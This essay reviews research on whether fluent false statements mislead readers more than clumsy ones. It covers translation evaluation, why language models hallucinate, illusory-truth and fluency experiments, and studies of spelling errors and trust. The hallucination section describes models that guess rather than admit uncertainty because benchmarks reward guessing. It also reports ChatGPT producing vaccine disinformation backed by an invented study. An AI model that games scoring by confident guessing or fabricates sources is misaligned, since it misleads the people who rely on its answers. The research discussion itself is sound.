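# Whether fluent falsehoods do more harm than clumsy ones

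## The argument and its terms

A false statement can be well written or badly written, and readers may respond to the two versions differently. Here is one medical claim in both forms:

- Antibiotics shorten the average cold by about two days.
- Antibiotic's shortens the averge cold by abuot two day.

Both sentences are false for the same reason, which is that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Anyone who believes either one may press a doctor for a useless prescription and get side effects with no benefit. Suppose a thousand people read the clean version and another thousand read the misspelled one. Most people would probably guess that the first group would come to more harm, because the misspelled sentence looks careless. Whether that guess is right has become a practical question with the spread of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because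 their prose is nearly always clean and some of what they write is false.

The reasoning behind the guess, and the advice people draw from it, goes like this:

1. Readers can judge at a glance whether a text is fluent. Often they cannot judge whether it is true.
2. They believe fluent text more readily than clumsy text, and they check it less.
3. People act on what they believe, and acting on a falsehood does damage.
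4. So of two texts with the same false content, the fluent one does more harm.
5. Anyone who builds, tests or chooses a text generator should therefore put veracity before fluency.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) made an early version of this argument about machine translation. People who read foreign news through a translation program can easily tell whether the English is good, but they usually can't tell whether it matches the original. Martindale and Carpuat called fluent but wrong translations "misleading" because they may lead a reader to a false conclusion.

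The first three steps are claims about how people behave, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. Readers might forgive typos, or believe a false sentence and do nothing about it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors as a form of misinformation, still called the persuasiveness of such errors speculative and asked for evidence. The final step, from "fluent falsehoods do more harm" to "put veracity first", also requires weighing the benefits of good prose against its harms. If good prose makes falsehoods more believable, it presumably does the same for truths, and garbling sound medical advice can also do harm.

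### Fluency, veracity and neighbouring terms

Fluency here means how natural and well formed a text is in its grammar, spelling, word choice and flow, regardless of its content. Veracity means whether the text is true. The two sentences about antibiotics differ in fluency, but both are false.

Psychologists use a similar term, "processing fluency", for something else, which *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes as "the subjective ease with which information is processed". Wording affects it, but so do print, repetition and familiarity. Someone who has heard the antibiotics claim five times will take it in easily even with the typos, while a flawless sentence in pale grey type is hard to read. Much of the classic laboratory evidence concerns processing fluency, so it bears on the argument only to the extent that good prose produces the same feeling of ease.

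Assertiveness is how certain a text sounds. "Antibiotics may shorten some colds" is as fluent as the original sentence but much less assertive. Researchers can vary fluency, assertiveness and content independently. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models received five sets of instructions. Some change only whether the answer should be correct, some ask for persuasive delivery, and one asks for a falsehood stated with maximum certainty.

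Discernment is how well readers tell true statements from false ones, not how readily they believe statements in general. Someone who believes everything or nothing has no discernment. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 81 participants rated fluent fabrications and true texts. Without a display of evidence to help them, they gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). The participants clearly failed to discern true from false, but we can't conclude that fluency was the cause, because these ratings don't show how clumsier fabrications would have scored.

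Adequacy, a term from translation research, is how far the output preserves the meaning of the source. It is closely related to veracity but distinct from it, because a faithful French translation of the antibiotics claim is fully adequate and still false.

Translation researchers have long judged meaning separately from polish. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recounts that the ALPAC report of 1966, an early American review of machine translation, proposed measuring "intelligibility" and "fidelity". The modern pair of scores dates from trials that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the early 1990s. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (1993), White, O'Connell and Carlson had nine people who spoke only English score translations from French, Spanish and Japanese. They first judged, fragment by fragment, how much of the content of a human translation appeared in the machine's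 version, and then how well formed each sentence was.

The method became standard in the programme. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that evaluators scored fluency without seeing the correct translation, so they did not know whether the content was accurate. Hutchins (1997) summed up the measure as whether the output reads like good English, "irrespective of accuracy".

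In January 1994, systems that translated French into English scored between .339 and .554 for fluency and between .548 and .786 for adequacy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the systems seem to have conveyed more than their awkward English suggested. A reader who distrusted them because of their style would have been too cautious.

WMT, the main recurring contest in machine translation, scored both fluency and adequacy when it began its evaluations in 2006. Since 2017 its official measure has been adequacy, partly because researchers had found that the two scores rose and fell together. Where fluency and accuracy go together, judging by fluency is a sensible shortcut, but it can mislead readers when a text is fluent and inaccurate.

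### Why a language model writes clean falsehoods

Language models can be fluent without being accurate because of how they learn. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account, points out that this text has no labels for true and false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so those mistakes disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't learn it by practising word prediction. The model can still learn how sentences about birthdays are written, and it completes them with a plausible date.

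Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's account of the same title, gives an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, which were all in the correct format but wrong.

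The paper also proves that errors of this kind would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of plausible strings, half of them valid and half of them random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter for this pile: call a string valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

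error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies at that cut-off. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, and |V|/|E| is also small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones at a high rate. Consequently, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

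Missing knowledge explains only some of the false answers that language models give. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of similar scientists. In one example, the question describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein, because the link between Einstein and relativity is so common in its training text that it outweighs the "not". Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2% when the names were the only options. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

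False answers are still avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, and it was right almost as often (22% against 24%). Rates have since fallen a long way, though the remaining errors are as well written as everything else. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that figure for a Google model on factual questions in a November 2026 benchmark, the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right.

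### Error and deceit

The mistakes discussed so far were unintended, but people also use language models to deceive. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned of both soon after ChatGPT appeared, in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. He wrote that such a system, when asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, may mistakenly answer that porcelain helps "to balance the nutritional content of the milk". In another case, the researcher Shawn Oakley tested how easy it would be to use ChatGPT to deceive by asking it for vaccine disinformation. It produced a false statistic and supported it with an invented study in a real medical journal.

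The distinction between deliberate and unintended falsehoods is harder to draw when a chatbot repeats a hoax. Shao notes that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims already circulating online, sometimes even after the charity had published its corrections. The reader gets the same false sentence whether it comes from a hoaxer who may have meant to mislead or from a chatbot that has no such aim.

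Intent makes little difference to the steps about belief and action, but it matters a great deal to the recommendation at the end. A company that wants its model to be accurate can put veracity first, while a propagandist wants the falsehood and finds fluency useful.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

To test whether fluency makes a falsehood more harmful, an experimenter should keep the falsehood the same and change the writing. One group reads the clean sentence about antibiotics and another reads the version with mistakes, with the same source, length and degree of certainty. Any difference in belief then comes from the wording.

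Much research instead compares text written by machines with text written by people. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, ask whether misinformation from language models will cause more harm than misinformation written by people, and approach the question by comparing how hard each is to detect. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 participants tweets by Twitter users and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand than the users' accurate tweets, and its false tweets were more compelling than the users' false ones.

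That doesn't show that fluent text beats clumsy text, because too much else changes at once. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that researchers found machine-written propaganda relies on vague sources ("according to researchers") and often ends with an appeal to values such as fairness or growth. Either feature could sway readers, and neither depends on grammar. Likewise, a finding that machine text is no more convincing than human text would be little evidence about fluency if the human writers also wrote well.

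Rewording the same material can change more than its fluency. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) showed readers scientific texts either in the original or after they had passed through a chain of AI systems. Readers found the passed-along versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive. But the chain had made cautious language more certain as well as smoother, so we cannot attribute the added credibility to fluency alone. Readers' intentions to act did not rise to match, which is a reason not to assume that a more believable falsehood does more harm.

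### The "epistemia" position

Some critics of language models would say that this argument addresses the wrong problem. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of judgment, so that users feel they know something without having weighed the evidence. They agree that fluency and confidence make outputs seem more accurate than they are, which they call an "illusion of veracity". But their main claim is that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and persists even when a system's answers are correct.

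The two views call for different remedies. In the five-step argument, the damage comes from people believing false content, so a fluent system that was never wrong would do none of it. For Quattrociocchi and colleagues, that system might be worse than today's, because people would have even less reason to check anything. They therefore don't think making accuracy the first priority would help. They want tests of how a system handles uncertainty, disclosure of what checking it did or did not do, and limits on where its output may replace human judgment.

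The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, and parts of it look overstated. It describes language models as unable to withhold an answer, but one model declined half the questions on a factual test. The paper's reply is that "I'm not sure" from a model is only more text, with no inner sense of doubt behind it. Yet Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity did carry information about whether its answers were accurate. This objection does not rule out the worry that readers will stop checking, which concerns people's habits more than how models work. Testing that worry would require a study of how long use of accurate, fluent answers affects people's willingness to check, since experiments that compare fluent falsehoods with clumsy ones cannot settle it.

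## How ease of reading makes a statement seem true

The second step of the argument, that people believe fluent text more readily, rests on a mechanism psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Readers feel how easy or hard a statement is to take in and treat that feeling as information about the statement, so an easy one seems a little more likely to be true.

People treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, even though the effort of reading a sentence about antibiotics tells you very little about antibiotics. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* suggests that this happens because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. Ease is sometimes a fair reason to believe a claim, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But a clear text colour also makes a claim easy to read, and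 readers don't reliably separate these two sources of ease. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other influences on how easily people process information, including handwriting, fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

Statements that are easy to read may seem true because they feel familiar. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, compared repetition with colour contrast as sources of ease. They point out that repetition is a reasonable clue to truth because a fact has one true version and many false ones, so the version people keep meeting is more likely to be the true one. Easy print might have some of the same effect by making a new statement feel like one the reader has met before. In an experiment by Parks and Toth (2006) that varied only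 how legible the statements were, readers tended to believe the ones they found more familiar.

### The colour experiment

The best-known test of the mechanism varied only the colour of the letters. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 students to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Sixteen named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, half of them false.

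Reber and Schwarz showed students statements on a white computer screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students called a statement true more often when its colour was easy to read. They judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often than that.

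The design isolates ease well, because colour has no bearing on where Osorno is. It also removes almost everything else a reader might use to judge a statement, since the students had no author or surrounding text to go on and many presumably knew nothing about the obscure cities.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Silva and colleagues give a d of only 0.13 for the colour experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the easy condition would be higher than one from the hard condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

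No single reader would notice a shift that small, but it could matter if a great many people read the sentence. Suppose a million people read a false claim in pale type and half of them accept it. If darker type raised everyone's inclination to believe it by 0.13 standard deviations, about 50,000 more people would accept it.

Repetition has a larger effect. In the usual experiment, people read some statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 of these studies, and Silva and colleagues quote its estimate as d = 0.49.

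That estimate is probably somewhat too high. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. Correcting for this gave an estimate of 0.37 on g, a closely related measure. The effect itself is solid. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, fixed their hypotheses and methods in a registered report. The 567 people they analysed rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth on average and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared whether the second session came immediately, a day, a week or a month after the first.

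Some colour experiments have found much larger effects than Reber and Schwarz's. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found an effect of 0.51 when a high-contrast statement followed several low-contrast ones, so that its ease came as a surprise. An experiment by Unkelbach (2007) found effects from 1.09 to 1.65, but its participants had first judged easy statements and received feedback, and in those trials colour contrast predicted the right answers. They may have been applying a rule they had just learned, so this is poor evidence about what readers do unprompted.

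| What made the statements easy | Source of the figure | Effect size | Chance that a score from the easy condition is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear colour | Reber and Schwarz | 0.13 | 54% |
| Repetition, corrected for missing studies | Ye and colleagues | 0.37 | 60% |
| Repetition | Dechêne and colleagues | 0.49 | 64% |
| Clear colour after several pale statements | Hansen and colleagues | 0.51 | 64% |
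| Clear colour, in an experiment with training | Unkelbach | 1.09 to 1.65 | 78% to 88% |

The colour effect has also been hard to replicate. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce Hansen and colleagues' result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, but they did not believe them more. A sudden change of contrast made no difference to belief either. Aktepe and Heck then pooled their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

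### Whether all ease works alike

Many psychologists used to assume that it doesn't matter what makes a statement easy to read. If so, repetition would have a larger effect than the small one colour has only because it eases reading more, and good prose could be placed on the same scale.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tested this assumption by varying colour contrast and repetition together. They reworded the repeated statements so that the letters would not become familiar. A participant might first read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" and later judge "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Some participants rated how true the statements were, on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and others rated how pretty the statements looked.

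High contrast raised the average truth rating from 4.26 to 4.36, while repetition raised it from 4.09 to 4.52. Contrast raised the average prettiness rating by a full point, and repetition had no detectable effect on it. In a second experiment, the 102 participants learned which question they would answer only after the statement had disappeared. Contrast then changed truth ratings by 0.24 and repetition changed them by 0.82. Colour contrast did affect truth ratings in both experiments, but much less than having seen the content before.

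Vogel and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to the kind of ease that suits the question, such as ease of seeing when they judge looks and ease of understanding when they judge truth. The evidence is mixed on how far people keep the two apart. Unkelbach found that people who had learned to distrust clear colours also came to distrust repeated statements, but Silva and colleagues found no such carry-over when both kinds of ease were present at once.

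If Vogel and colleagues are right, the five-step argument is moderately stronger. Clumsy grammar makes a sentence harder to understand, and ease of understanding is closer to the kind of ease that affected judgments of truth than to the ease of reading red letters on white. Prose quality might therefore affect those judgments more than colour does.

However, repetition may not work through ease. According to referential theory, a rival account, people judge a statement true when its parts fit together with what they have in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom (2017) in which people read that "Othello" was Verdi's last opera and later judged the statement that "Falstaff" was. Reading the first statement made the second quicker to process, but people believed the second less because it contradicted the first. Vogel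 and colleagues reply that response times mix ease of seeing with ease of understanding, so they are a poor measure of the kind of ease that affects belief.

This dispute matters for generated text because a chatbot's answer is often new to the reader. If repetition works by strengthening memories, a polished sentence the reader hasn't seen before gets none of that benefit, and the effect sizes of 0.37 and 0.49 are weak evidence of how much polish can make a statement seem true.

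### Changes of wording

Experiments that change a statement's wording but keep its meaning test the argument more closely. In the most famous, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) took unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and made versions that didn't rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

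In an earlier paper, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) reported that people found the two versions equally easy to understand but still judged the rhyming ones more accurate. So if ease was responsible, it was a subtler kind than ease of understanding. The result could also be explained by rhyme being pleasant or sounding like folk wisdom. The experiment does not appear to have had a preregistered direct replication, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

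Antimetabole, a related device that has had more testing, repeats words in reverse order, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and Sharpinskyi (2020) compared such sayings with versions that replaced the repeated words, so that the second sentence became "Happiness is wanting what you receive". People rated the originals as significantly more accurate in three studies out of four, but the differences were tiny. The largest, 6.28 against 6.08, was less than a tenth of the standard deviation (2.21). In the fourth study, people also took less time to judge the originals, which explained part of the difference in rated accuracy.

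A third effect of wording failed to replicate. Hansen and Wänke (2010) had found that people were more likely to believe trivia worded concretely than trivia worded abstractly. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, repeated the experiment twice with larger samples, including one of 253 people at two sites who used the original pencil-and-paper format. They found no effect larger than the smallest size they had considered worth detecting. Henderson also reports this result in a doctoral thesis.

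Together, the wording experiments suggest that style can influence belief, but only slightly. They are also limited as evidence about fluency, because every version they used was decent English. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks" has nothing wrong with it, so the rhyme experiment compares plain prose with ornamented prose. Experiments with spelling and grammar directly test whether a mistake reduces belief more than an ornament increases it.

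### From trivia to whole passages

The effect could be larger or smaller for a chatbot's answer than for these materials. The answer is longer, so small advantages might accumulate from sentence to sentence, though none of the experiments above tested that. It also gives the reader more to judge by, such as whether the reasoning holds together and fits what the reader already knows. Researchers usually choose trivia because participants won't know the answer. Vogel and colleagues suggest that ease may count for more when readers have nothing better to judge by, which would make the effects larger in the laboratory than outside it.

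The repetition studies give some support to that suggestion. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an average effect of 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because a headline prompts more caution. The effect varied even more with what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they had just read it and 0.10 if they had judged whether it was true. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer passively may therefore be more open to this influence than someone who asks whether each sentence is right. The comparison is across studies of repetition, so applying it to polished prose is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

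### When the reader knows better

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) checked what participants knew and found that repetition raised belief in false statements even among people who knew the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that ease mattered only when people were guessing, but the study's statistical model suggested that people sometimes go by ease without consulting what they know. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) similarly found that repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer.

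More recent experiments give knowledge a bigger role. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed seven sets of data, including those of Fazio and colleagues, and found that the data could not settle whether people consult ease or knowledge first. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. A model in which people rely on ease only when they can't answer from knowledge fitted the results well, but one in which they consult ease first fitted badly.

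Some of that decline may come from arithmetic, because a normal-sized effect on people's judgment can change the number of believers only slightly when few would have believed the statement anyway. If half of people would have accepted a statement anyway, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations in their inclination to say "true" raises acceptance to about 64%. If only 2% would have accepted it, the same shift raises acceptance to about 5%.

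In the second experiment in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact*, 126 students read a hint before each statement. Before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for instance, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Relevant hints made students much better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the repetition effect. So knowledge helps readers reject most of what they know to be false, but it doesn't seem to remove the influence of ease on their remaining judgments.

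### Readiness to believe and discernment

Ease could raise belief in falsehoods by making readers readier to accept everything or by weakening their discernment. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. Let H be the share of true statements that someone calls true, and F the share of false statements that the same person calls true. Then

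discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

readiness: C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A negative C means a bias towards answering "true". (Despite the similar symbol, d′ has nothing to do with the effect size d.)

Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones, and easier reading adds five percentage points to both. The reader becomes more trusting, with C falling from −0.14 to −0.27, but discernment hardly changes, rising from 0.78 to 0.80.

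Silva and colleagues' results look much like this. In their second experiment, which had usable data from 47 students, C was −0.13 for new statements and −0.49 for repeated ones, with no reliable difference in d′. But the statements were so hard that d′ was close to zero throughout, so repetition had almost no room to reduce the students' ability to tell true from false.

Studies with easier material are more informative, and they show no sign that repetition harms people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. Ye and colleagues estimated the repetition effect at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments of *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact*, repetition increased the perceived truth of true statements significantly more than that of false ones. If anything, this kind of ease slightly improves people's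 ability to tell them apart, perhaps because readers' own knowledge also supports the true statements.

The five-step argument is compatible with this, because it only requires that people believe a false sentence more when it is easy to read. But this does mean that ease of reading has a benefit as well as a harm. Suppose good prose adds five percentage points to the acceptance of every statement, and someone reads statements from a system that is right 95% of the time. On average, that reader will accept about five more true statements for every 100 they read, and one more false statement for every 400. If the statements come from a propagandist and 95% of them are false, the numbers are reversed.

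## How spelling and grammar mistakes lower trust

Researchers test how mistakes affect trust by adding spelling and grammar errors to some copies of a text, leaving the content unchanged, and asking people how much they trust each version. In most of these experiments the mistakes lowered trust, but in a few they made little or no difference.

### Misspelled advice on a health forum

In *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (2020), Witchel, Thompson and colleagues showed 301 people in the UK advice about multiple sclerosis, laid out like posts on an unmoderated health forum. The nine excerpts were 70 to 100 words long, and each had four versions: clean, with five misspellings, with five words or phrases in needless capitals, and with both. Every participant read one version of each excerpt and rated it on an unnumbered slider from "completely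 untrustworthy" to "completely trustworthy", which the researchers recorded as a score from 0 to 100.

The misspellings were obvious but easy to decode, such as "pisitive" and "esstimate". Participants did not know the experiment was about spelling, but they rated the misspelled versions 8.86 points lower than the clean ones. Capitals lowered ratings by 6.41 points, and misspellings and capitals together lowered them by 14.33, close to the sum of the separate effects.

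Witchel, Jones and colleagues then varied the number of misspellings in a similar experiment with 100 people, reported in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022). The penalty was 5.91 points for two misspellings and 13.55 for five, or a little under three points per mistake.

| Mistakes in the excerpt | Study | Points lost out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
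|---|---|---|---|
| Two misspellings | Witchel and colleagues, 2022 | 5.91 | 2.58 to 9.23 |
| Five misspellings | Witchel and colleagues, 2022 | 13.55 | 8.71 to 18.39 |
| Five misspellings | Witchel and colleagues, 2020 | 8.86 | 6.11 to 11.61 |
| Five uses of needless capitals | Witchel and colleagues, 2020 | 6.41 | 3.86 to 8.96 |
| Five misspellings and five uses of capitals | Witchel and colleagues, 2020 | 14.33 | 11.55 to 17.11 |

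The two estimates for five misspellings are compatible, since their intervals overlap. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 10 points.

Witchel and colleagues take the steady fall as evidence that readers add up mistakes rather than write an author off at the first one. That is true of the average, but the average could also fall steadily if each reader suddenly lost trust after a certain number of mistakes, as long as that number varied between readers. The fall presumably levels off at some point. In a study of French recruiters by Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux (2017), ten spelling errors did no more damage than five.

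These effects are fairly large compared with those of colour and repetition. In a pilot for the 2020 experiment, the standard deviation of each excerpt's ratings was between 19 and 28 points. A loss of 8.86 points is therefore roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 in the original colour experiment and 0.37 for repetition. The comparison is loose because rating a paragraph's trustworthiness differs from judging whether a sentence is true.

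### Mistakes compared with content

Mistakes lowered trust by roughly a third to a half as much as differences in what the excerpts said. In the 2022 experiment, the most trusted excerpt scored 28.58 points higher than the least trusted one, after allowing for mistakes. Five misspellings lowered trust by 13.55 points, or 47% of that gap. In the 2020 experiment, the gap was 26.68 points. Misspellings alone lowered trust by a third of that amount, and misspellings with capitals lowered it by just over half.

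Content still mattered more than spelling. According to the 2022 model, the most trusted excerpt would score about 63 with no misspellings and 50 with five, while the least trusted would score only about 35 with none. Participants were told that a rating in the middle meant they would want more proof. Five misspellings would therefore lower the most trusted excerpt from a little above the middle to almost exactly the middle, which fits the claim that people are more inclined to check clumsy text.

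However, the researchers chose excerpts that varied in how trustworthy people found them, so the gap between excerpts doesn't measure the difference between true and false advice. They also did not report separate penalties for accurate and inaccurate advice. The results show that mistakes make readers more suspicious of advice in general, but not that mistakes help anyone tell good advice from bad.

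### Effort or a judgment about the author

Mistakes could lower trust in two ways. A misspelled word may make the text harder to read, and so make it seem less true. Or readers may conclude that an author who can't spell "estimate", or didn't bother to check it, may have been just as careless about the facts.

There is some evidence for the effort explanation. In an experiment by Appelman and Bolls (2011), people read error-free news stories faster than versions with ten grammatical errors. They also remembered the error-free stories better and found them more credible. But this doesn't show that slower reading caused the distrust, because noticing mistakes may make people both slow down and think less of the author.

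Boland and Queen (2016), in *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, asked 83 people to rate possible housemates on the basis of short emails. Three typos, such as "abuot", lowered the writer's score by 0.47 on a seven-point scale. Three confusions of words that sound alike, such as "your" for "you're", lowered it by 0.22. Boland and Queen had expected the confused words to do more damage, because they suggest ignorance, while a typo suggests only haste. They suspect that typos did more damage because strange strings of letters are easier to notice, which is partly a matter of reading ease. But they argue that ease can't be the whole explanation, because readers with different personalities reacted differently to the same mistakes. Extraverts, for instance, were more lenient.

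The best evidence that mistakes lower trust by changing how readers judge the author comes from experiments that vary the apparent reason for a mistake. *To Err is Human?* (Cox, Cox and Cox, 2017) describes two. Vignovic and Thompson (2010) found that people tolerated errors in an email more when they believed the sender was from another culture and writing in a second language. Carr and Stefaniak (2012) found that people forgave errors more readily when the message appeared to come from a smartphone. A typo is equally hard to read whatever caused it, so reading effort doesn't explain why people were more forgiving when a mistake had an innocent cause.

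Readers also draw different conclusions from different mistakes. In *The Effect of Types of Language Mistakes on the Persuasiveness* (2024), 325 people read versions of a Facebook post that differed only in their errors. Readers blamed typos on haste and saw the writer as rash, but blamed misspellings on limited ability and saw the writer as less intelligent. The errors also indirectly made readers less accepting of the writer's claims, which bears more directly on the five-step argument than their opinion of the writer does.

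In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) had 445 recruiters in Flanders rate fictitious CVs with zero, two or five spelling errors. Two errors lowered the stated chance of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and five lowered it by 18.5. Recruiters also thought that applicants who made errors had less mental ability, conscientiousness and social skill. Those impressions accounted for just over half of each drop, with mental ability accounting for the largest share, about 32% of the drop.

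That breakdown is less certain than the penalties. The researchers controlled the errors but not the impressions, so something else might have affected both the impressions and the decision to interview. And recruiters are supposed to judge the applicant, whereas someone reading about multiple sclerosis mostly wants to know about the disease. Still, forum readers seem to reason in a similar way. When Witchel and colleagues asked a separate group of 30 people how they chose their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, while only 20% mentioned things they already knew.

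Spelling and grammar mistakes probably lower trust more by making the author seem careless than by making the text harder to read, though the extra effort may well add to the distrust. Judging human authors this way is often sensible, because someone who didn't check the spelling may not have checked the facts either. It is much less useful with a language model, which may spell everything correctly without having checked any facts.

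### Experiments in which mistakes mattered little

The largest of these experiments found no general loss of trust from mistakes. In *If You Make a Mistake, Fix It*, Gramacho, Garcia and colleagues (2022) showed 1,648 Brazilians a short text about who should have the yellow fever vaccine, presented as either a story on the news site G1 or a WhatsApp message. Some people read a version without errors, and others read versions with minor or major grammatical errors, like "There are others people". Two other versions had no errors but were labeled "corrected" or "updated".

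Grammatical errors did not reliably change the text's credibility, people's intention to get vaccinated or their willingness to recommend the vaccine. The text was more credible on G1 than on WhatsApp. A later analysis of the G1 versions alone found one significant difference, with the "corrected" story scoring 6.27 out of 7 and the one with major errors scoring 5.83. This is weak evidence that errors lower credibility, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the story with major errors did not score reliably below the plain, clean version.

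A small sample can't explain this result. About 330 people read each version, enough that the experiment would very probably have detected a penalty of a third of a standard deviation, or about 0.45 points on the seven-point scale. That penalty is near the low end of the range for five misspellings on the health forum. The mistakes weren't especially sparse either, with seven altered phrases in roughly 150 words.

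The topic is a more likely explanation. Yellow fever vaccination had been prominent in Brazil and nearly everyone there supported it, so readers had good reasons to accept the text however it was written. Only 8.9% of them rated its credibility below the midpoint. They may also have missed some of the mistakes, since a wrong verb ending is harder to spot than "pisitive". Gramacho and colleagues did not check whether readers had noticed them.

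According to NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles*, Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach found that grammatical errors can lower the perceived quality and credibility of news stories, depending on how many there are. Their experiment used 30 errors, while the earlier one by Appelman and Bolls used ten. Two misspellings were enough to lower trust on the health forum, but those excerpts were no longer than 100 words, and two mistakes would be easier to overlook in a full news story. A false article with an occasional slip may therefore lose very little credibility.

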